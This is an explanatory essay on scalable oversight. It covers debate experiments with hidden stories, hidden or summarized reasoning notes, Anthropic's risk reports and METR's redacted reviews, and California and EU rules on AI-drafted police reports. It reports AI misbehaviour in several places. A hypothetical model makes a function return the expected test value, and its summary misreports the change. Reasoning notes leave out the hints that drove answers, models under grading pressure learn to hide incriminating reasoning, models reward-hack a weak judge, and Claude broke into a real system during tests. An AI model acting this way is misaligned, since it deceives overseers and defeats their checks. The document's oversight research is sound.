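Caseworkers who doubt an AI summary can open the interview transcript, and the Berlin students could open every gauge. Researchers in AI oversight have instead withheld the source from the person judging, to measure how much a judge can verify without it. They expect AI systems to produce more and more work that is too long or difficult for people to check directly. The search for ways to supervise such work is called *scalable oversight*.

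### Rating a book summary without reading the book

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to summarize whole novels. The training needed people to rate summaries, and having them read a novel each time would have cost more than 50 times as much as the OpenAI team's method, which split the task into parts. Software cut each book into about 200 passages, and the model summarized each one. The software then joined these summaries in groups of 10 to 13 for the model to summarize again, and this repeated until one summary covered the whole book, usually after four rounds in all.

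In each round, raters compared two summaries of the same input and picked the better one. In the first round, the input was a passage from the novel. In later rounds, it was a set of summaries the model had written earlier, and raters had instructions to judge accuracy against those summaries, not the book.

In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand. The wider chapter makes clear that this means a dance, but the passage alone doesn't, and the model wrote that it was "her hand in marriage". A rater who sees only the passage could easily accept this. The marriage proposal is then part of the input for the next round, so raters would count a summary that mentions it as accurate. A summary that somehow restored the dance would contradict its input, so the rater would have to mark it down even though it was correct.

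Small errors also add up. If a fact has a 95% chance of coming through each round correctly, it has about an 81% chance of surviving all four, although a rater in any one round would see only one error in twenty. Some material is especially likely to disappear, and Wu and colleagues give the example of small hints of love or resentment that are each too minor for a chapter summary but together make up a major theme of the book.

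OpenAI paid two people to read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rate finished summaries of them. Their ratings were significantly lower than those for any single step. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored six out of seven, but the average score was well below that of summaries written by people. Without readers who knew the books, OpenAI would have had only the higher step-by-step scores.

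Someone with all the intermediate summaries can trace an isolated fact back to the original passage. Wu and colleagues also thought that letting raters consult the book might have reduced the build-up of errors, but this would have complicated the project, and their model could take in only about 1,500 words at a time. Current models can read a whole novel at once, so they no longer need to work in stages, but people still can't read a novel for every rating. Consulting the book also helps only if something in the summary looks wrong, and a marriage proposal in *Pride and Prejudice* wouldn't make a rater suspicious.

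### One round of a debate

Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues at OpenAI proposed a different approach in 2018, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question and a person decides which is right. They hoped lying would be harder than exposing a lie, so that the honest side would usually win.

Testing this requires questions whose answers the experimenter knows but the judge doesn't. Researchers have mostly used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts. They chose science fiction stories of about 28,000 characters, and questions that most people got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but everyone got right with unlimited time. The debaters can read the story but the judge can't, and general knowledge is little help because the stories are made up.

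For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) ran such debates with people in every role, most of them from New York University's debate team. The judge first reads the question and two possible answers, and gives a probability for each, usually close to 50%. Each debater then writes an opening statement of up to 750 characters without seeing the other's. Up to 250 of those characters can be quotations from the story, and software checks and highlights the quotations. The judge reads both statements, asks questions and updates the probabilities. The judge can then stop, or accept a small penalty for another round in which the debaters answer each other.

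The scoring rule discourages bluffing:

judge's score = log₂(p) − 0.05 × extra rounds

where p is the final probability the judge gives to the correct answer. Ignoring the penalty, a judge who stays at 50% scores −1. Putting 90% on the right answer scores −0.15, but putting 90% on the wrong one scores −3.3.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) includes part of a debate between two copies of a model about why a family is travelling together. The first debater argues that they are missionaries who want to colonize new planets, and quotes a character called Reba, who looks forward to "a good-sized community" with plenty of babies. The second argues that they hope to make money, and quotes Grampa, who says he made a hundred million dollars and calls his relatives "vultures" waiting for him to die. Both quotations are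 genuine. The first debater then dismisses Grampa's remark as a personal grievance, and the second objects that Reba is talking about having children, not founding a colony. The judge has to choose an answer from this exchange.

Most of these experiments compare debate with "consultancy", in which the judge hears from a single adviser. The experimenters assign the adviser the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that everyday use of AI often has this structure, with one person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. The analyst who asked a chatbot about the Chinese ship's cargo was in that position.

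### How much of the gap debate closed

In Michael and colleagues' study, judges were right 84% of the time when humans debated and 74% when they heard from one human adviser. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and advisers, judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with one adviser, too close to tell apart. GPT-4 was at the time poor at misleading judges, who chose the wrong answer in 13% of the sessions in which it defended that answer, compared with 40% when a human adviser did.

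*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used only AI debaters, but made them more persuasive. In the main test, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument and a second step selected the most convincing. Both people and AI models served as judges. The people made 953 judgments in the final test and were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with one adviser.

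To see how far this makes up for not reading the story, Khan and colleagues compare it with the accuracy of judges who have no help and of judges who have the full text:

share of gap closed = (accuracy with debate − accuracy with no help) / (accuracy with full text − accuracy with no help)

For Khan and colleagues' human judges, this is (88 − 60) / (89 − 60), or 97%. The table applies the same formula to the other results.

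| Experiment | No help | One adviser | Debate | Full text | Gap closed by one adviser | Gap closed by debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | 50% | 74% | 84% | 92.5% | 56% | 80% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 debaters | 50% | 80% | 78% | 92.5% | 71% | 66% |
| Khan and colleagues, human judges | 60% | 78% | 88% | 89% | 62% | 97% |
| Khan and colleagues, AI judge | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% | 13% | 63% |

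The 97%, which would make debate almost as good as reading the story, is probably the least reliable share in the table. Khan and colleagues took the 89% for people with the full text from the QuALITY paper instead of testing such readers themselves. The readers in that paper also answered harder questions that Khan and colleagues left out, so Khan and colleagues expected the true figure for their own questions to be higher. If careful readers would have answered all of those remaining questions correctly, debate closed only 70% of the gap (28 / 40). The 60% for judges with no help adds uncertainty because it comes from a separate set of 24 questions.

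Michael and colleagues' endpoints are also estimates. The lower one, 50%, is chance, which fits the judges' opening probabilities. The upper one, 92.5%, is based on debaters' opinions about whether the official answers were right. The AI judge's figures are firmer because Khan and colleagues measured all four conditions themselves. They also put debate's share at about 60% on a larger set of 400 questions.

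In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested AI judges on nine kinds of question, three of which relied on an article hidden from the judge. On those three, every judge except the weakest did better with debate than with no help. But every judge did best when it could read the article, and Kenton and colleagues conclude that information is "best used directly, even by a weak model".

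They also questioned the comparison with a single adviser, since real advisers aren't wrong half the time. When they let the model choose which answer to defend, it was correct on 88% of the hidden-article questions. Judges were then more accurate overall with one adviser than with a debate, presumably because agreeing with the adviser was usually right. But when the model had chosen the wrong answer, judges were much more likely to notice in a debate. An organization might therefore prefer a single adviser if it cares about average accuracy, but it has good reason to prefer a debate if it relies on the judge to catch mistakes.

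### What a verified quotation proves

The quotation tool searches the story for the exact words a debater has quoted and marks them as verified if it finds them. This gives the judge a little independent access to the story, because the judge can be sure the words are in it without trusting either debater.

The AI judges in Khan and colleagues' study did worse when debaters could argue but not quote the text, and better when debaters could only quote than when they could do both. Debaters on the wrong side apparently gained more from explaining things in their own words than debaters on the right side did. Of 16 human judges who answered a survey, 81% said they relied mostly on the quotations. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified evidence, a debater defending the wrong answer could make up a different story.

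But an exact match proves only that the words are in the source. If a character says "I will never leave you", the tool can't show that the character is lying or that they leave on the next page. It also can't show whether the source is right. If someone had run such a tool on the military's target database, it would have verified the label that marked the school in Minab as a military building.

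Debaters also choose which words the judge sees. In Michael and colleagues' human debates, debaters revealed an average of 3.5% of the story. The opponent should supply any missing context, but often doesn't. Khan and colleagues examined all 161 wrong judgments in their final test. In 67% of the wrongly judged debates, the honest debater had chosen poor quotations, often missing a passage that would have settled the question. When judges had a single adviser instead, their main problem was getting the adviser to reveal evidence against its answer, which they failed to do in 74% of the cases they got wrong. If the adviser quotes nothing against its answer, the judge can't tell whether no such passage exists or the adviser is hiding one.

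Sometimes both debaters have a reason to leave out the same passage. This should be rare in the experiments, because one of the two answers is nearly always correct and its defender benefits from quoting any passage that proves it. Outside the laboratory, both answers can be wrong. Suppose two AI systems debate whether the vacuum pumps on a ship are for enriching uranium or for making missiles, and one line of the manifest lists the buyer as a dairy. Neither system gains by quoting that line, so the judge might order a boarding even though every quotation they saw was genuine.

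A judge who could open the page around a quotation, or search the document for the buyer's name, might find the line. The experiments deliberately prevented this to imitate a future in which people can't follow the evidence AI systems use. A supervisor whose documents are long but readable doesn't have to accept the same restriction.

### What later experiments support

The earliest results were negative. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) found in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* that giving people one argument for each answer didn't make them more accurate. Later that year, the same team added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, but people still did about as well without the arguments as with them.

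The later successes may not come from the back-and-forth either. Khan and colleagues' AI judges were no more accurate after additional rounds, and their human judges did equally well whether or not they could ask questions. Arnesen and colleagues closed most of the accuracy gap between one adviser and a full debate by showing the judge two one-sided speeches, each written without seeing the other side's arguments. Real debate did have one advantage in their study, because training models to win debates raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points, while training advisers to persuade brought no such improvement.

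Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, suggest that some of debate's gains when the judge cannot read the story come from finding evidence rather than from better checking of arguments. If so, the gains would offer less support for Irving's original idea, which depends on debaters exposing each other's lies. But a supervisor with no time to read a long file would still benefit from having two opposing advocates pick out the passages that matter.

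None of the 2026 experiments described here repeats the comparison using a story hidden from the judge, so the shares in the table are for models from 2023 and 2024. Newer models are probably better at finding the right quotation and at defending a wrong answer. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, more persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, while more persuasive advisers made the judge less accurate. But in 2024 Kenton and colleagues found only a weak benefit from stronger debaters.

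Elasky and colleagues tested what debate adds when nothing is hidden from the judge. Weaker AI models judged stronger models' answers to programming and logic problems, with or without comments from an AI critic. The critic clearly helped in three of the five pairs of models and made no difference in the other two. Where it helped, the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less of its own checking when a critic was present. A second opinion can therefore reduce checking, as the automated aid did for some of the Berlin students. Letting the two sides reply to each other again made no measurable difference.

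Debate may be more valuable in training than in a single decision. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind team trained a model on mathematics problems, using the verdicts of a weaker model, the judge, as the reward. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and its accuracy fell as training went on. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% rather than 72.6% and held up for much longer. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap left by training without a critic. The critic also learned to exploit the judge by writing comments so long that it won almost every time, until the team limited them to 150 words.

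The newest evidence on human judges comes from *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). People answered questions about little-known scientific and technical developments, then read arguments by Claude Opus 4.5, which had no hidden text to quote. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while hearing from a single adviser didn't help. This supports the earlier finding that people judge better when they hear both sides, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

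Carro and colleagues also asked some people about a related topic that the debate hadn't covered. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. They take this as a sign that the benefit carries over, but chance could easily explain a difference of that size. Combining several people's answers and giving more weight to the confident ones raised accuracy more, from 45.8% to 65.3%. Among AI judges, debate improved GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, although that drop could be chance.

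## Reviewing AI models through summaries and redacted evidence

In the debate experiments, researchers hid a story from the judge to measure what the judge could verify without it. AI companies also withhold evidence about their own models, for commercial and security reasons. Reviewers often get only a summary of how a model reached an answer, and reports on whether a model is dangerous may leave out the most useful passages.

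### Who can read a model's working notes

Before they answer, reasoning models write working notes, which researchers call the *chain of thought*. On a hard problem, these notes can run to many pages as the model tries an approach, finds a mistake and starts again. They are mostly in ordinary language, so a person can read them far more easily than the numbers inside the model.

When OpenAI launched its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it hid the model's notes and showed users a summary. Anthropic at first showed Claude's notes in full, but with Claude 4 in May 2025 it began using a smaller model to condense the long ones. The table combines the two companies' announcements from that time with the experience of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models.

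| Reader | What they could see |
|---|---|
| Chatbot users | A summary, or short notes in full for Claude 4 |
| Business customers | Usually the same, though Anthropic invited those who needed the full notes to contact its sales team |
| The developer's own monitors | The full notes, which AI models often read on the staff's behalf |
| Outside evaluators | Whatever the developer agreed to share, such as GPT-5's reasoning in METR's 2025 evaluation |

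OpenAI said it hid the notes partly for competitive advantage, since a rival could train its own model on them. It also wanted to use the notes for monitoring. If users could read them, the company would have to train the model to keep anything offensive or unsafe out of them, and the model might learn to hide its intentions as well. This argument is serious because hiding the notes from users may make them better evidence for the monitors. Anthropic's guide for developers said that summaries prevent misuse.

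Even a company's own staff can read only a tiny part of what its models write. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had reached the real internet during security tests. The AI agent that ran the search missed a set of transcripts. Staff came across them in August while assembling material for METR and found a fourth incident in which Claude had broken into a real system.

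Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. A person spending one minute on each would need about 77 years of full-time work. The wider search found no other incident as serious, but the staff relied on Claude to review its own transcripts, so a blind spot in the model could have affected both the transcripts and the review.

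### Errors in the summary and errors in the notes

Suppose a programmer asks a model to fix a function that fails a test. The model writes in its notes that it can't find the bug and will make the function return the number the test expects. The summary reads, "Adjusted the function so that it passes the test." The programmer could find out what the model did by reading the notes.

The notes can also be wrong about why the model did something. Suppose the programmer mentions liking a certain software library, and the model recommends it. The notes list speed and good documentation as the reasons, but the model would have recommended any library the programmer had mentioned. The programmer would find the same false reasons in the full notes as in a perfect summary. To check them, the programmer would have to ask again without mentioning a preference and see whether the recommendation changed.

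No developer appears to have published a figure for how often its summaries misreport the notes. Most outsiders can't measure this because they never see both the summaries and the notes. The nearest evidence comes from a 2026 investigation by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, into an attack by AI agents on the company Hugging Face. The investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and used GPT-5.6 Sol to help analyse them. According to *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), the model repeatedly left out evidence, made errors and was too confident. This evidence includes no error rate, and it concerns the analysis of whole transcripts rather than the summary of one set of notes.

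In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), an Anthropic team measured how often models' notes leave out what drove the answer. The team asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the team checked whether its notes mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's notes mentioned it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's 39%. If summaries kept four out of five of Claude's mentions, their readers would learn about the hint only 20% of the time. Both models are old now, and newer ones may do better or worse.

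A model can easily use a hint without writing anything down, though. A long task forces it to do more of its work in the notes, which can then be very informative. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes using AI to review GPT-5's reasoning. The review detected many cases of cheating and helped the evaluators conclude that the model probably wasn't underperforming on purpose.

Training can make a model's reasoning notes less reliable. If developers reward notes that look good, the model may learn to leave out the incriminating parts without changing its behavior. This seems to be a current problem at Anthropic. *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi's commentary on the company's August 2026 risk report, lists exposure of the reasoning to "Grading Pressure Quite a Lot" among its topics.

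### The October review: risk low, monitoring weaker than it looked

Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Part of the August edition, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), covers misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. It breaks the argument into eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. An appendix describes how the company monitors its own use of the models and where that monitoring falls short. Anthropic rated the risk as low, up from very low in February.

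In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), also thought the risk was probably low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or training. That reason will weaken as the models become more capable. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

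Jurkovic and colleagues had read the internal version, which contained examples that Anthropic left out of the public one. Those examples led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Suppose a company publishes ten tests of its monitoring, nine of which succeeded, and withholds five more, of which only one succeeded. Readers will calculate a 90% success rate, but the rate across all 15 tests is 67%. This can happen even if the company doesn't intend to mislead anyone. An example of failed monitoring may show others how to evade the monitoring, so the evidence that most damages the company's case can also be the most dangerous to publish.

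Public readers can check whether the eight claims, if true, would support a rating of "low", and whether METR's objections make sense. They can't see the withheld examples, so they can't tell how common the odd cases were or whether METR gave them too much or too little weight.

METR's review was also limited because Jurkovic and colleagues relied solely on the internal report. They describe the review as relatively lightweight. If Anthropic's staff had overlooked an incident when they wrote the report, as they overlooked the set of transcripts in July, METR would have missed it too. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. METR states that the company made no redactions and that none of the conclusions changed during Anthropic's checks before publication.

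### The November assessment: twice as fast, evidence withheld

METR had much better access when it next studied how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

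The main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores into one scale. METR compared the index's growth since October 2025 with its growth between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Recent pace compared with the earlier one |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse it | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
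| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 wouldn't be surprising |

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. On the main estimate, the pace without AI's help would be about 1.2 times the earlier one. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work. AP's (2026) summary, that Anthropic is developing its systems "around twice as quickly" as a year ago, omits both that limitation and the wide range.

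METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic told them the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had negotiated the right to disclose that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore have some record of where the findings came from, but they can't inspect most of the key evidence.

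Outsiders can check some of this by running benchmarks on the models Anthropic has released and estimating how fast the scores are rising. But they can't test the unreleased models or see how much the staff rely on AI. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the acceleration, but the public can do little to check this because Anthropic treats its computing figures as commercially sensitive.

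The redactions matter more because the evidence was ambiguous. METR writes that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment, whereas with a single decisive number they would only have to trust METR to copy it correctly. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that "most" of the METR staff involved reached the conclusion, so perhaps not all of them did.

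### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR's access also let it compare Anthropic's public and private accounts of this acceleration. According to Brinsa, the company said in its public August report that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

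The public sentence matched Anthropic's central estimate, so it wasn't false. But readers couldn't tell from it whether the factor was 1.97 or 1.2, or that Anthropic thought it might be above two. The sentence hid this uncertainty, just as a score of "67% hostile" hides the conflict between three sensors. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy has an early-warning threshold for AI-accelerated research. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agree that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but think it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

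In an earlier review, METR (2026) reported in May that Anthropic's February risk report had made a smaller mistake, counting a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR also thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to reveal much about the risk. It accepted the report's conclusion only because of evidence from elsewhere, and would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the report alone.

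### Access for evaluators in place of publication

Beyond what the law requires, Anthropic decides what the public sees. The company explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It proposes instead to give outside evaluators deep access and have them share evidence and "reasoned conclusions". In October it started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Boero reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that the company can't veto the team's conclusions. It can still require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

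This improves on the terms of the October review. An evaluator who can look through internal records may find things that nobody put in a report. Without a veto, Anthropic also can't suppress an unwelcome verdict, and METR's published criticisms suggest that METR is willing to give one.

But the public still has to judge the evaluator. Cotra (2026), who worked on the Hugging Face investigation, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outside scientists will have to trust evaluators not to lie, but shouldn't have to trust their judgment on hard scientific questions. If evaluators publish only a verdict, outsiders can't tell a thorough investigation from a friendly one, and other companies can't learn from the details or try to reproduce them. Cotra accepts that some redactions are unavoidable, and thinks a careful reader of the Hugging Face report can interpret it about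 as well as the people who wrote it.

The November assessment falls well short of that, and it isn't typical of METR's work. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered several companies, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where noted. The November assessment's subject probably explains much of the difference, since a company's competitors want details of how it speeds up its research.

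Anthropic could answer part of Cotra's objection without publishing anything more. SecureBio or Accenture, two other evaluators it already works with, could read the redacted evidence and make its own estimate before seeing METR's. If that estimate were 1.3 times as fast, readers would learn that the "twice as fast" figure depended heavily on who interpreted the evidence. If it were near two, they would have more reason to believe the figure, although both evaluators would still depend on Anthropic's records being complete.

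## Legal rules on what a reviewer must be able to see

AI companies still decide most of what outsiders can see of their models, but lawmakers have begun to set rules in some other fields. When AI helps write a police report, California's SB 524, passed in 2025, requires the police department to keep records that someone can check later. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people overseeing high-risk systems, in areas such as education, criminal justice and asylum, be able to understand and overrule the output. Neither law expressly requires a reviewer to look at the recording or document behind a result, but California's does require a record that identifies the recording.

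### How Draft One writes a police report

Draft One is a report-writing tool from Axon, a large supplier of police body cameras. According to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), when an officer stops recording, the camera's audio uploads automatically and software transcribes it. Five minutes later, the officer can select one or more recordings, enter the type of incident and the seriousness of any charge, and choose a length from about 200 to 800 words. The software suggests details that the transcript may lack, and the officer can type or dictate them. A language model then writes the account in the first person, as if the officer had written it.

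The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, found that Draft One uses a variant of ChatGPT that works only from words and doesn't process the video. If a man silently raises his hands, the draft can't include it unless somebody on the recording describes it or the officer adds it. Axon therefore advises officers to narrate aloud during a call and to repeat what people tell them. If the audio lacks a needed fact, the model leaves a bracketed placeholder for the officer to replace.

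An officer checking a draft is in a better position than most of the reviewers in earlier cases. The recording and its transcript appear beside the text, and the officer was usually there, so memory offers an independent check, as it does for an asylum caseworker who conducted the interview. But when an administrator creates a new user role, people in that role can by default read transcripts but not play recordings, which weakens the officer's ability to check the draft. If the software transcribed "I didn't hit him" as "I did hit him", the draft and the transcript would agree, and the officer could catch the mistake only by listening to the audio or remembering what was said.

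Axon blocks Draft One by default for felonies and for incidents that end in an arrest, but departments can lift the block. Departments can also switch on two safeguards against careless review. The first inserts absurd sentences, such as one about an international spy network of highly trained squirrels, which the officer must remove before submitting the report. The second requires the officer to change between 10% and 40% of the words.

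These safeguards require officers to edit the draft, but neither requires them to compare it with the recording. An officer can spot the squirrels without listening to the audio. Moving words counts as changing them, so an officer could probably meet the 10% requirement in a 400-word draft by moving one long sentence. The doctors who edited AI-drafted messages but left the planted errors in would have passed this kind of test.

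Before submitting the report, the officer types their name under a statement that it accurately represents "my recollection of the reported events". Departments can change the wording, but the standard version doesn't require the officer to confirm that they have listened to the recording.

### The first draft that Axon didn't keep

When EFF investigated Draft One in 2025, the software didn't save the model's draft. Once an officer had pasted the edited version into the department's records system and closed the window, the original disappeared. Nobody could then tell which sentences the model had written or how often officers corrected its drafts.

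In one of EFF's examples, a suspect says "yeah" only to show that they are listening. The model might record this as agreement, or even a confession. Someone who has only the finished report can't tell whether the model misinterpreted the "yeah" or the officer chose those words. An officer who had lied could also blame the software.

Axon had deliberately left the drafts out. Its product manager told a panel that "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. Another Axon director compared Draft One to a word processor and pointed out that officers don't have to save every version of a report they type.

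The comparison to a word processor is partly fair, because early drafts contain half-finished thoughts, and a lawyer could use an innocent correction to make an officer look dishonest. But the AI chooses words for the officer, which a word processor doesn't do. EFF replies that an AI-assisted report has two authors, so there should be two records. That seems right, at least for the model's first version, which is the best evidence of what the model got wrong. The "headaches" Axon wanted to spare its customers could also include requests from defendants who have a good reason to see that version.

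Some departments couldn't list the reports that AI had helped to write. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that such reports weren't searchable. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, could find them by keyword because it required a standard disclosure sentence in each one, and a search returned more than 3,000 from December 2024 to March 2025. According to a commentary in Policing Insight, Lafayette and Fort Collins, Colorado, had intentionally turned off the software's default disclosures.

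### What SB 524 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 524 on 10 October 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026. The law added section 13663 to the Penal Code to cover reports that AI drafts from camera recordings or an officer's dictation. The table sets out the section's main requirements.

| Requirement | What a later reader can learn | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
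| The report names each AI program and states that AI wrote all or part of it | Whether AI was involved | Which sentences AI wrote |
| The officer signs to confirm having reviewed the report and that its facts are true | Who takes responsibility | What the officer compared the report with |
| The agency keeps the first AI draft for as long as the report | What changed between the two | Whether either one matches the recording |
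| An audit trail identifies who used the AI and which footage it drew on | Which recording to open | Whether the recording still exists |

Suppose a report states that a man named Smith "agreed that he had taken the bicycle". A defence lawyer who gets the first draft finds the same sentence there, so the model wrote it and the officer left it in. The audit trail leads to the recording, where Smith says "yeah" while the officer is halfway through the question. The lawyer could have found the error from the recording alone, but the draft shows that the model introduced it. That matters to a department that wants to know whether its software often misreports a "yeah" as a confession.

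If neither version mentions that a man silently raised his hands, comparing them wouldn't reveal it, and someone would have to watch the video. Section 13663 requires agencies to keep the audit trail for as long as the report, but it doesn't require them to keep the footage that long. Other rules may, but if they don't, the trail could eventually refer to footage that no longer exists.

The first draft can also be hard to interpret. According to Axon, the system records only that an officer typed or dictated details before the model started writing, not the details themselves. If the draft mentions a knife and nobody on the recording does, a reader can't tell whether the model invented it or the officer entered it. Keeping the officer's details would show which happened, but SB 524 doesn't mention them.

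SB 524 gives the reviewer provenance but leaves access to the raw evidence to other rules. It doesn't require an officer to play the recording before signing. It also doesn't address whether defendants get the draft and the audit trail, which a commentary in the Kiowa County Press lists among the unsettled questions. This matters a good deal to defendants because they are the most likely to contest a report. In a California Senate press release supporting the bill, Kate Chatfield of the California Public Defenders Association said that police narratives too often "become the default truth".

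A rule that officers must replay everything would be hard to defend, because an hour of footage takes about an hour to watch, which could easily cancel the time the tool saves. It might work better to require officers, before signing, to play only the passages behind any admission, threat or consent to a search. These passages are short, and a mistake in one of them can decide a case.

### The first year in California

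Axon's guide describes a feature, planned for December 2025, that keeps the model's original draft. It is off by default so that departments can update their policies first, but a California department that uses Draft One must turn it on. A second setting automatically deletes each draft when the recordings it is based on expire. Axon warns departments not to use this setting if they must keep reports longer than recordings. A department that missed the warning could break the law each time a recording expired.

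The San Diego Police Department (2025) told its staff in an order that the law requires every department to have a policy, whether or not it uses AI. A June order from the department, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use and Prohibitions* (2026), barred officers from using generative AI to write reports, search warrants or other official documents. The department described the output of such programs as unreliable and warned that the programs could expose the personal details of victims and witnesses.

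Seven weeks later, the department asked companies for information about AI tools for writing reports, without committing to buy any. A contract would be worth an estimated $500,000 to $3 million, according to *San Diego Police Department Is Weighing Using AI to Write Police Reports* (McWhinney, 2026). The department wants officers to spend less time on reports so they can respond to calls sooner, but officers must stay in control of the content.

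Prosecutors in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, have been stricter than California's legislators. EFF reports that their office decided not to accept any police narrative written with AI's help.

There seem to be no published figures yet on how many Californian reports carry the disclosure, how much officers change the first drafts, or how often a draft contradicts the recording. Fresno would be a good place to start collecting them, since its police were already using Draft One when the law passed, according to the radio station KVPR (2025). Before 2026, researchers would have had no first drafts to study. EFF, which supported the bill, saw the retained drafts as a way for judges, defence lawyers and auditors to tell who wrote what.

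### Article 14 and the power to overrule

The AI Act classifies a system as high-risk if it is part of the safety equipment of certain products or if its use is listed in Annex III, which includes education, asylum and criminal proceedings. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a European Commission estimate that 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

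The European Commission's text of *Article 14* requires companies to design these systems so that people can oversee them "effectively". They must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, and "disregard, override or reverse" that output. They must also be able to stop the system safely, with a stop button or something similar. The design must help them "remain aware" of automation bias.

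Almost all of this concerns the output. Suppose a system flags a welfare applicant as probably committing fraud and displays its reason, which is that a tax record shows a higher income than the applicant declared. The official reviewing the case understands the explanation, knows the system sometimes makes mistakes, and can reject its conclusion with one click. That might well satisfy Article 14. But if the tax record belongs to someone else with the same name, the explanation describes the system's reasoning accurately and is still wrong about the applicant. The official would have to open the record to find out, and Article 14 doesn't expressly require the system to allow that.

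A court could read such a requirement into the word "effectively", since an official who has no way of finding errors can hardly oversee a system effectively. The wording is general partly because one article has to cover exam grading, border checks and medical devices, and no single list of evidence would suit them all. For some systems, the raw data would be thousands of numbers that mean nothing to a person, and a good explanation would help more. The EU plans to fill in the details through harmonised standards, which are technical specifications that companies can follow to show that they comply. These standards could state which records an official must be able to open in each field.

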